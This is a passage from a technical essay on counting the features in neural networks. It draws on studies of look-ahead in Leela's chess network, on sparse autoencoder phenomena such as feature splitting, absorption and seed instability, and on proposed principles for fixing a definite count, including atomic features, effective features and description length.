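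Neumann and Gros point out that Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks solved puzzles better when every position counted equally in training than when common positions counted more. This is the best evidence that rare patterns matter in chess, and it supports the view that strong play draws on a large stock of them. It doesn't show how many patterns are needed, or whether the network stores them or has learned a method for working them out.

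### Calculation instead of stored patterns

The main objection to the case for many features is that a network can learn to calculate. If it can compute what a knight on a given square would attack, and then what would follow, it doesn't need to store thousands of separate patterns for forks, pins and mating attacks.

Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's chess network looks ahead to some extent. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Each has a best first move, a best reply and a best follow-up. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. When they copied the square where the follow-up move would land, the average effect was large enough to lower the chance of choosing the right first move from 50% to 13%. The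 most influential of the squares with no such role would lower it only to about 37%.

To test how the network uses this information, they then blocked some of its heads. If the follow-up was a knight move, for example, they stopped the knight heads from carrying information out of the square where the knight would land. In 60% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as lowering the chance of the right first move from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. They also trained a probe that identified the landing square of the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

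Together these tests are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But they cover difficult puzzles with one clear solution, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How much it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

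Looking ahead reduces the number of patterns a network has to store, but the network then needs features for choosing which moves to examine, because it can follow only a tiny part of the 22 billion seven-move lines. It needs other features to evaluate the position where it stops. More layers might allow longer calculation, but Ruoss and colleagues found a limit to the benefit. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 16 layers solved 81.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 79.5% for those with either 8 or 32 layers.

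Calculation also doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read out the move that Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that the network was still looking ahead in these positions, but it usually replaced a check or a capture, often one that sacrificed a piece, with a quieter move.

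The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had failed before, but it also failed 129 that it had solved.

The preference for safety may still be useful. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated about 600 points above the version that stopped one layer earlier, even though most of the overriding happens in that last layer. Evidently, either the rules of thumb that fail in unusual puzzles help in ordinary games, or the last layer also contains other things that help. Leela's network has learned to calculate, but it still depends on a large amount of other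 learned knowledge.

The chess network Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can raise its skill without changing its weights. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in a version with eight layers and 23 million parameters. At each level, Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a move changed. The average depth of the heads that mattered increased with rating for every type of move tested, even blunders. It increased most for knight forks of king and queen, by 0.88 layers, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces.

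Checkmates in three moves shifted no more than checkmates in one, though we might expect the longest solutions to shift most if greater skill mainly meant calculating further. For knight forks, an early head that is also used for forks by other pieces kept contributing about as much as before, while the effects of two later heads grew to between four and eight times their original size. This looks more like adding specialised features to general ones than running the same calculation for longer.

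The same experiment gives a hint that forks may have their own feature after all. The shift for a full knight fork was larger than the shifts for the check and the queen attack added together, whereas in the smallest Maia-3 the two parts explained nearly all of the fork's score. A larger network may add a specific feature for a common and valuable combination, even if it doesn't strictly need one. But the two experiments measured different things, and Litman suggests using transcoders to settle the question. The number of heads also doesn't give the number of features, since one head can carry information about many features.

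### What a proof about larger boards can establish

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no method can make perfect play easy in chess on boards of every size. Their version of chess uses n × n boards, with one king per side, more of the other pieces as the board grows, and no rule that ends long games in a draw. Any program that correctly determines the winner from every position must take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

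For addition, one short program can print the circuits for every size. The theorem rules out a similar program for chess, one that quickly prints perfect networks whose sizes grow no faster than some fixed power of n. If such a program existed, anyone could print the network for a given board, run it, and find the winner far faster than the theorem allows. The theorem doesn't rule out small networks that somebody would have to discover separately for each board size.

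The theorem doesn't set any minimum for ordinary chess. It describes how running time grows as n increases, and is compatible with any running time when n is 8. It also applies to perfect play from every position, including contrived ones on enormous boards that no sensible game would reach. Neither grandmasters nor Leela play perfectly. A long running time also doesn't have to mean many features, since the two-line procedure for perfect play takes so long only because of the number of positions it visits. Showing that strong chess needs many features would require a proof that no small network of limited depth can reach a given strength on the 8 × 8 board.

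## The case that there is no single number to find

The arguments for few features and for many both assume that a chess network has a definite number of them. Sceptics doubt this because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with larger dictionaries usually produce more latents that make sense to a person, so the number of apparent features grows with the size of the dictionary. Some of the new latents may stand for features that the smaller dictionary missed. Others may each cover only part of a feature it already had, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each kind.

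### Why a larger dictionary divides features

Suppose a chess network uses two dimensions of a layer to mark passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. The activations in those dimensions are (0, 0) without a passed pawn, (4, 3) with one on the kingside, and (4, −3) with one on the queenside. The first value is 4 for a passed pawn on either side, and the sign of the second depends on the side.

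If an SAE has only one latent for passed pawns, its best choice is the direction (1, 0), which represents any passed pawn. It reconstructs both points as (4, 0), with a squared error of 3² = 9. With more latents, the SAE can remove the error in two ways. It can keep the general latent and add one for each side, or it can replace the general latent with two latents, one pointing at each point. The table gives the loss for a position with one passed pawn and a sparsity coefficient of λ = 1.

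| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | Active latents | Sum of coefficients | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any passed pawn | 9 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Any passed pawn, plus one latent for each side | 0 | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| Kingside passed pawn, queenside passed pawn | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The two narrow latents remain, and the general latent disappears. Training would shrink the coefficients slightly, but this doesn't change the ranking. Two latents that fire together reach the point along two sides of a triangle, 4 one way and 3 the other, while a single latent goes straight there, a distance of 5. The sparsity penalty increases with the distance travelled, so the direct route always has a lower penalty if the dictionary has room for it.

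Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out how far splitting goes in an idealised version of SAE training. With an unlimited dictionary, an optimal solution gives a separate latent to each ray that runs from a central point through at least one data point, except that it can ignore data very close to the centre. Splitting therefore stops only when there are no more distinct directions in the data to separate, and the number of those directions has little to do with how many properties the network distinguishes.

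Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, observed this effect in a small language model and called it feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one fired on base64, a code that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 4,096 had three such latents, and one of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third fired on strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers did not recognize at first.

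These divisions reflected the model's behaviour to some extent and weren't just artefacts of the SAE. The latent for digits, for example, affected the model's predictions differently from the latent for letters, because the model receives adjacent digits as a single unit and so seldom has to predict a digit after a digit. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the choice of dictionary size would matter less than it seems. But latents from one dictionary could both split and merge in the next, so we can't read the successive totals as levels of detail in one fixed list.

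### The latent that missed the word "short"

A general latent sometimes remains in a larger dictionary but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. They showed Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a few words with their first letters and asked it for the first letter of another word. Linear probes could predict the letter from the model's activations. For each letter, the researchers looked for the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's.

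One latent looked like a detector for words that start with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. It was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction to the activations.

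Chanin and colleagues then tested whether this contribution mattered. Switching off the "short" latent changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had replaced the general "starts with S" latent for this word, which they call feature absorption.

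The cause is again that the longest side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two combined. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length one at right angles, representing the word with two latents gives a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single latent along their sum gives 1.41. The merged latent is never wrong, because every "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, one latent represented the first without the second and another represented both at once. The SAE still had four latents for four features, so the total can be correct even when the individual latents don't match the features.

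Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Enlarging the dictionary to catch more features therefore also produces more latents that track a general feature but fail to fire on some examples of it for no apparent reason. Because of absorption, describing a single behaviour can also take many more latents than the behaviour seems to need.

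### New latents and new versions of old ones

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied much larger SAEs to the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger of two SAEs had latents for chemical elements that the smaller one didn't represent. It seems to have found new features, rather than splitting an existing one as seemed to happen in the base64 case. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of units that can't be broken down further.

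They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it increases the error, the smaller SAE already had that information and now represents it twice, so they replace the corresponding old latents with the new one.

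There are too many combinations to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents were new compared with the smaller SAE's 768, and adding them all reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 largely duplicated what the smaller SAE already represented. Some of these resembled several old latents at once, so they were more like combinations of old latents than subdivisions of one.

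The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, while the larger ones use much of their space to describe the same information in more specific terms. This process did not end at any size, as five of the eight SAEs show.

| Dictionary size | Average active latents per input | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
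| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

SAEs with 3,072 or more latents all use about the same number of latents for each input, but in larger SAEs these come from a larger total set. The error falls by less as the SAEs grow, but it is still falling at the largest size, so there is no natural size at which to count the features.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents can be broken down. They trained a second SAE to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one dictionary from a list of 2,304 parts, using about four parts per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein was broken down into parts such as scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. To check whether the breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also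 resembled the latents of smaller SAEs.

This is weaker evidence than the stitching. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so it left much of what distinguishes one latent from another unexplained. Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't prove that the network has no feature for Einstein. A language model needs to recall facts that are true of Einstein and of no other famous German scientist, so it may have a use for an Einstein feature as well as the more general features it breaks down into.

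### The same data, a different list

Training an SAE starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If latents were simply the network's features, two SAEs that differ only in their seeds should end up with the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They paired the latents of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as a match if the latents had a similarity of at least 0.7 both in the direction that makes them fire and in the direction they add to the reconstruction.

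In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a match. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a much smaller model, 42% did. Paulo and Belrose trained nine of the smaller SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. By this standard, the nine together contain more than 100,000 different latents. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger SAEs also overlapped less, whereas we would expect them to overlap more if they were converging on one true list of features.

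Other SAEs produce a much more stable list of features. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of the latents had a close counterpart. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports similar training results across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier SAEs were smaller and used the standard sparsity penalty, while theirs kept a fixed number of latents active for each input. Their own tests confirmed that the standard penalty gives more overlap. The list's stability therefore depends on the kind of SAE as well as on the network.

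The unstable latents may also matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues showed how such latents can arise from a stable structure. If a feature occupies a plane instead of a single direction, several latents have to share the plane, and different runs can place them at different angles. The SAEs then recover the same plane with different latents. In a case like this, the list of latents changes with the seed, even though nothing suggests that the network's own structure is vague.

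### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* why the usual quality tests are not strict enough to settle which latents to count. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, along with control versions that were limited in what they could learn. In the most successful control, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

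| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a written description in predicting when a latent fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An SAE can have thousands of latents with good descriptions even though training has hardly moved their directions. With so many latents, some will line up with any given concept by chance.

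The control is not completely random, however, because a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. A turn of 37 degrees is enough to give a latent a similarity of 0.6 to a feature that it was unrelated to at the start. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random directions completely, the share of the variation reconstructed fell to 0.58. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

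Better tests may be possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with labels people gave to photographs. Its new scores clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations, which several existing scores failed to do. But an untrained SAE and random activations are easier controls to beat than SAEs whose directions can still turn by 37 degrees. A count of "good" latents will mean little until a test can also reject those SAEs.

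### Curved features and the coastline comparison

The features described so far each have their own direction and a strength, but some features are curved sets of points, which researchers call feature manifolds. For example, the networks that learned modular addition placed the numbers on circles, with each number at its own angle.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a single circle. With 4 latents, each covered a broad arc. With 8 or 24, the arcs were narrower and the loss was slightly lower, and adding latents could keep lowering the loss until there were dozens. The number of latents used for this one feature therefore depended on how many the researchers allowed.

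If every feature in a dictionary is a simple direction, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features. If a common feature is curved, it may be better to give it extra latents than to use them on rare features. In the paper's simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because it spent nearly all of its latents on the curved one. Counting its latents would overstate the number of features it found by a factor of more than 30.

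It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. It depends on how common the rarer features are and on the shape of the curved ones. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in both angle and distance from the centre, the SAEs didn't divide up the shape in this way, and extra latents soon stopped helping. If features in real networks also vary in strength, the problem may be small.

This kind of dependence is often compared to the length of a coastline, an example the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot made famous in 1967. A surveyor with a shorter ruler can follow smaller inlets and so measures a longer coast, and on a rugged coast the measured length keeps growing as the ruler shrinks. On this view, asking how many features a network has without giving a dictionary size is like asking how long a coast is without giving the ruler's length.

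The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If we measure a circle of radius 1 with straight rulers that fit around it exactly 4, 8 and 24 times, we get lengths of 5.66, 6.12 and 6.27. As the rulers get shorter, the number of steps grows without limit, but the total length approaches the circumference, 6.28. Latents are like the steps, so we can't tell from their growing number whether some other quantity, such as the number of separate curves or of dimensions those curves occupy, would level off.

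### Chess networks are not exempt

Most of these experiments used language models, image models or artificial data, but the same problems can arise in chess. Splitting requires only a sparsity penalty and a property with several varieties, such as passed pawns on different sides of the board. Absorption requires one property that implies another, which is common in chess. For example, a knight fork of king and queen always includes a check, so an SAE can build the "check" direction into a latent for the fork and leave its general check latent inactive during the fork. Dorrell's argument does not depend on what the data describe.

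The same ambiguity appears even in modular addition, which is about as narrow as a task can be. The 113 numbers on one of the network's circles lie in 113 different directions from the centre. We can describe them with one circular feature, with two directions (a cosine and a sine), or, by Dorrell's argument, with 113 latents in a large enough dictionary.

A narrow task limits the number of latents, because an SAE can't usefully have more latents than there are distinct inputs. This limit matters for modular addition, but chess has far too many positions for it to matter. A narrow subject might still make the gains from a larger dictionary fade sooner. If a chess SAE fills a larger dictionary with sensible latents, that alone is not evidence that chess needs more features. Absorption, like splitting, could also explain the low recall of some latents in the transcoder for Leela. These claims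 about chess are inferences, and only experiments on chess networks can show how large the effects are.

### From an arbitrary count to an indefinite number

An SAE can give an arbitrary count even when the true number of features is definite. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and the right number of active latents. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they reconstructed about 71% of the variation. The fourth kind recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only three of the 3,200.

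Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran a similar test with 256 features in 64 dimensions. None of 200 SAEs recovered the full set, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. Their latents fired about 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. The SAEs also didn't merge pairs of features as theory predicts for an optimal dictionary, so training can stop well short of the optimum that arguments like Dorrell's describe. In both experiments, the researchers had chosen the true features, so there was a correct answer to find.

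The claim that a network has no definite number of features therefore needs a further argument to show that descriptions with different numbers of features are equally true of the network. The passed pawns illustrate how two descriptions can fit the same activations equally well. We can describe the points (4, 3) and (4, −3) either as one feature for a passed pawn plus another for its side of the board, or as separate features for kingside and queenside passed pawns.

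We may be able to decide between them by looking at what the later layers use. If those layers respond only to the first coordinate, then "passed pawn" affects the network's play and the pawn's side of the board doesn't, so the network uses one feature. But suppose one later part responds to any passed pawn, a second only to kingside ones and a third only to queenside ones. Then the network uses all three properties, although they occupy just two dimensions and any two of them determine the third. We could count two features or three, and learning more about the network wouldn't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what should count as a separate feature.

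Nobody knows how much of a real network is like this last case. To show that it is typical, a sceptic would need two lists of features, of different lengths, that predict the same network's activations and the effects of changing them equally well. Leask and colleagues mostly compare how well dictionaries reconstruct activations, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

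## The case that a count can be fixed by a principle

Two lists of features can fit the same activations, but one may be shorter, use fewer features for each input, or take less space to write down. If we adopt one of these qualities as a standard and a single list is best, that list gives a definite count. Researchers have proposed several such standards, based on atomic features, effective features and description length. The evidence for them comes from proofs, networks that don't play chess, and small cases where we know the features in advance.

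### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues turn the usual account of how features sit in a layer into a postulate. There is a fixed list of M directions, which they call atoms, and the activations for any input x are exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where a₁ to a_M are the atoms. Each coefficient is zero or positive, and at most K of them are above zero for any one input. The directions must also be different enough that two combinations of up to K atoms never produce the same activations. Three arrows at 120 degrees on a sheet of paper meet this condition if only one feature occurs at a time, but not if all three can occur together, because then they cancel out.

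From this postulate and a condition on the inputs, they prove that the list of atoms is unique in a particular sense. Suppose the list has M atoms, with at most K active at a time, and another dictionary also reproduces every activation exactly. That dictionary can't always use fewer than K latents per input. If it has M latents and never uses more than K at once, it is the same list in a different order. If it has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K of them for some inputs. With 1,000 atoms and at most 20 active at a time, for example, a dictionary of 999 latents would need at least 40 for some inputs.

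The result is easiest to see when only one atom is active at a time. The activations then lie along M separate rays from the origin, and a latent used alone can cover only one ray. With fewer than M latents, at least one ray needs a combination of two. For larger K, the proof links each atom to the latents that rebuild it. If every input needs fewer than 2K latents, each atom can be paired with a different latent, so the dictionary has at least M latents.

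The theorem doesn't show that real networks have atoms. Peng and colleagues note that a reader could even take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate, since SAEs of different sizes and seeds produce different latents. Their answer is a second theorem, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary with m latents, fewer than M, let T(m) be the sum of the shares of all the atoms after the m-th. A well-trained SAE with the right number of active latents approximately recovers every atom for which

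pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the condition covers more atoms, starting with the most common. If this is right, a large dictionary mostly differs from a small one by getting further down the same list.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the theorem guarantees that an SAE with m latents recovers a number of atoms proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) measured how often latents fired in three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found values of α between 1.00 and 1.20 over most of the range. If atoms behave like those latents and α is 1.2, the guaranteed number for a dictionary of 131,072 latents is about 7 multiplied by an unknown constant, and doubling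 the dictionary raises it by only 12%. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the case for the principle depends mainly on experiments.

### Tests on dictionaries of nine sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, one from Google and one from NVIDIA. These models turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, which a search engine can use to find texts with similar meanings. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts. Each SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the two largest, instead of penalizing the sum of the coefficients.

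The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in all five larger SAEs whose direction had a similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing when the latents fired, instead of their directions, gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. The larger SAEs had about as many general latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. If a larger SAE only divided up old latents, the general ones should have disappeared.

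SAEs trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both collections. Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents each shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For comparison, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which lists the directions in which data vary most. Those lists shared at most 15% of their directions, and usually about 1%.

The third prediction is that general features which seem to vanish when a dictionary grows will come back once it is large enough to hold them separately from their special cases. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" in the Google model fired on four groups of words.

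| Dictionary size | Active latents | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, the SAE represents "starts with a" through separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". At the largest size, it has one latent for the letter and others for the two-letter beginnings. Average results for word beginnings, places and species were also best at the two largest sizes. But the largest SAE had four times as many active latents as the middle one. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs the same number of active latents, the dip disappeared, so an overly strict limit on active latents may cause much of the splitting attributed to dictionary size.

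For SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients, Dorrell instead found that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one does, whatever the angle between them. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, and none broke the condition behind this result. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in their largest SAE for the Google model. Both can be right, because a fixed limit on active latents does not penalise an extra one until the limit is reached. The choice of sparsity rule therefore still affects which features an SAE finds.

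These tests are good evidence that SAE latents are more stable than the sceptics' results suggest, but weaker evidence for a definite count. The theory is compatible with a wide range of results because the constant C is unknown, so it doesn't predict how many latents should match. The experiments also didn't determine M, which Peng and colleagues expect to be very large. If the postulate held exactly, an SAE with M latents and the right number active could reconstruct the activations without error, which would reveal the count. But the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained were still improving at 98,304 latents.

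A count of atoms would apply to a task, and not just to one network, only if different networks had the same atoms. The largest SAEs for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, counting two latents as shared if their firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.7. The overlap may be low because the SAEs didn't recover all the features, or because the networks have different features.

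"Atom" also has more than one definition. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the angles between directions differently. By its criteria, more than 99.8% of its atoms meet the conditions for a unique sparse description, compared with 68.2% of the latents in existing SAEs. In its experiments, SAEs recovered atoms reliably only above a threshold size. If such a threshold also appeared in chess networks, it would help indicate the right SAE size.

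### Which assumptions could fail for a game

The uniqueness theorem requires "rich" inputs. Every set of K atoms must occur together somewhere, and their strengths must vary so much that no finite number of fixed linear relations between them covers every case. Strictly, no finite game can meet this requirement when K is 2 or more, because finitely many positions give only finitely many combinations of strengths. The same is true of a language model that reads texts of limited length, so this failure is mostly a technicality.

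The rules of a game cause a more serious problem by preventing many features from occurring together. A knight and a bishop can't both stand on f3, and White can't have two kings. Many properties of a position are also either true or false, so a network might store each one at the same strength every time.

The theorem's atoms can differ from the features a network represents, as they do for the network whose input is a lone bishop on an empty board. We built that network to represent the bishop's square with eight directions for the files and eight for the ranks, two of which are active in each position. These 16 directions are not rich, because the bishop can't stand on two files at once. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 64 squares is rich, because only one latent is active at a time, so K is 1, and richness then requires only that every latent occurs. By the theorem, the 64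 latents are the atoms. The 16 directions are a smaller dictionary that uses twice as many latents per input, as the theorem allows.

The result would change if the network marked the file and the rank with strengths that varied independently, because a single latent per square could no longer reproduce the activations exactly. The recovery principle still holds when features exclude each other, as long as their strengths vary in this way, so an ideally trained SAE with 16 latents, two active at a time, would have to recover the files and ranks. For chess, then, much depends on whether networks store properties such as "the knight is pinned" at graded strengths, which researchers could measure.

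Where we look in a network also matters. Peng and colleagues studied the final output of models that summarise texts, and suggest testing the activations inside other networks next. The inner layers of a chess network also hold intermediate results, such as squares a future move might reach, and these may not combine as simply.

### Effective features

A different approach takes the latents from an SAE and gives more weight to those that account for more of the activity. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first work out each latent's share of the total:

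pᵢ = (sum of latent i's coefficients over all inputs) / (sum of all latents' coefficients over all inputs)

They then calculate the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly the latents divide the total, and convert it into a number of features:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

F = exp(H(p))

Bereska and colleagues call F the number of effective features and interpret it as the number of neurons a layer would need to represent the same features without overlap. F is n if n latents have equal shares, and close to 1 if one latent has nearly all of the total. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents fired at least once, but F was only 5,600.

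This makes the count less sensitive to splitting. Suppose four latents have equal shares, so F is 4, and one of them splits in half. The shares are now 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. H rises from 1.386 to 1.560 and F from 4 to 4.76, while the plain count rises from 4 to 5. In general, when a latent with share s splits into n equal parts, F grows by a factor of n^s. Splitting one of the four latents into 100 equal parts raises F to 12.6 and the plain count to 103. But when every latent splits into the same number of equal parts, F grows by the same factor as the plain count. If all four split in half, both double to 8.

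It also gives little weight to real features that are rare. If a million patterns follow Zipf's law and are equally strong whenever they occur, F is only about 10,900. This would be a serious drawback for chess if strong play depends on many rare patterns. A pattern that occurs once in 100,000 positions would barely change F, even if recognising it decided the game each time.

Bereska and colleagues checked whether F keeps growing with the dictionary. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three small tasks, each of which involves determining whether the number of 1s among four binary digits is odd or even. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and varied the sparsity coefficient λ. F levelled off as the dictionary grew when λ was 0.1 or higher, but it kept growing throughout the range when λ was 0.01, which they attribute to splitting. When λ was 10, the penalty suppressed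 the features altogether.

The levelling off shows that a larger dictionary doesn't always produce a larger count, but it doesn't show that the count is correct. For the lone-bishop network, an SAE with room for one latent per square would use 64 latents, so F would level off at 64 instead of 16. Bereska and colleagues also say that absolute counts depend on the SAE's settings, and recommend using F mainly to compare networks under identical settings.

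Their results for two simple algorithms, reversing a short sequence and sorting one, make a better case for F as an absolute count. The researchers tested networks that a program had built directly from written instructions and networks that had learned the task through training. Both kinds had an F of about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, although the constructed reversal network started with 45 dimensions. When the researchers gave the networks fewer dimensions than these counts, F fell with the number of dimensions and performance eventually collapsed. They suspect that nearly all the features are in use on every input, so the network can't save space by overlapping them.

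F can change a lot while the task stays the same. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply when the network moved from memorising examples to the general solution. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, reduced F by up to half in the odd-or-even tasks, and accuracy fell as well. F therefore measures one network at one stage of training, so we couldn't use a chess network's F to find the smallest number of features that chess requires.

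### The shortest description

The third standard treats a dictionary as a code for sending activations to another person. In *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), the sender transmits the dictionary once, then lists the active latents and their strengths for every input. The receiver rebuilds the activations to within an agreed error. The best dictionary is the one that makes the whole message shortest. This standard applies the minimum description length principle, a general rule in statistics for choosing between explanations of the same data.

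Leaving aside the dictionary itself, the message for one input takes at most about

(number of active latents) × (B + log₂ D) bits

where D is the dictionary size. It takes log₂ D bits to identify a latent and B bits to give its strength. A larger dictionary makes every identification longer, so it is worthwhile only if it sufficiently reduces the number of active latents. The table applies this to a layer of GPT-2 with B = 7. A token is a word or part of a word.

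| Method | Active latents | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Send all 768 activations directly | none | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last method, which is the figure you get by multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The SAE's message is the shortest either way, but the comparison somewhat favours the SAE because it loses 7% of the variation in the activations, while the other methods lose none.

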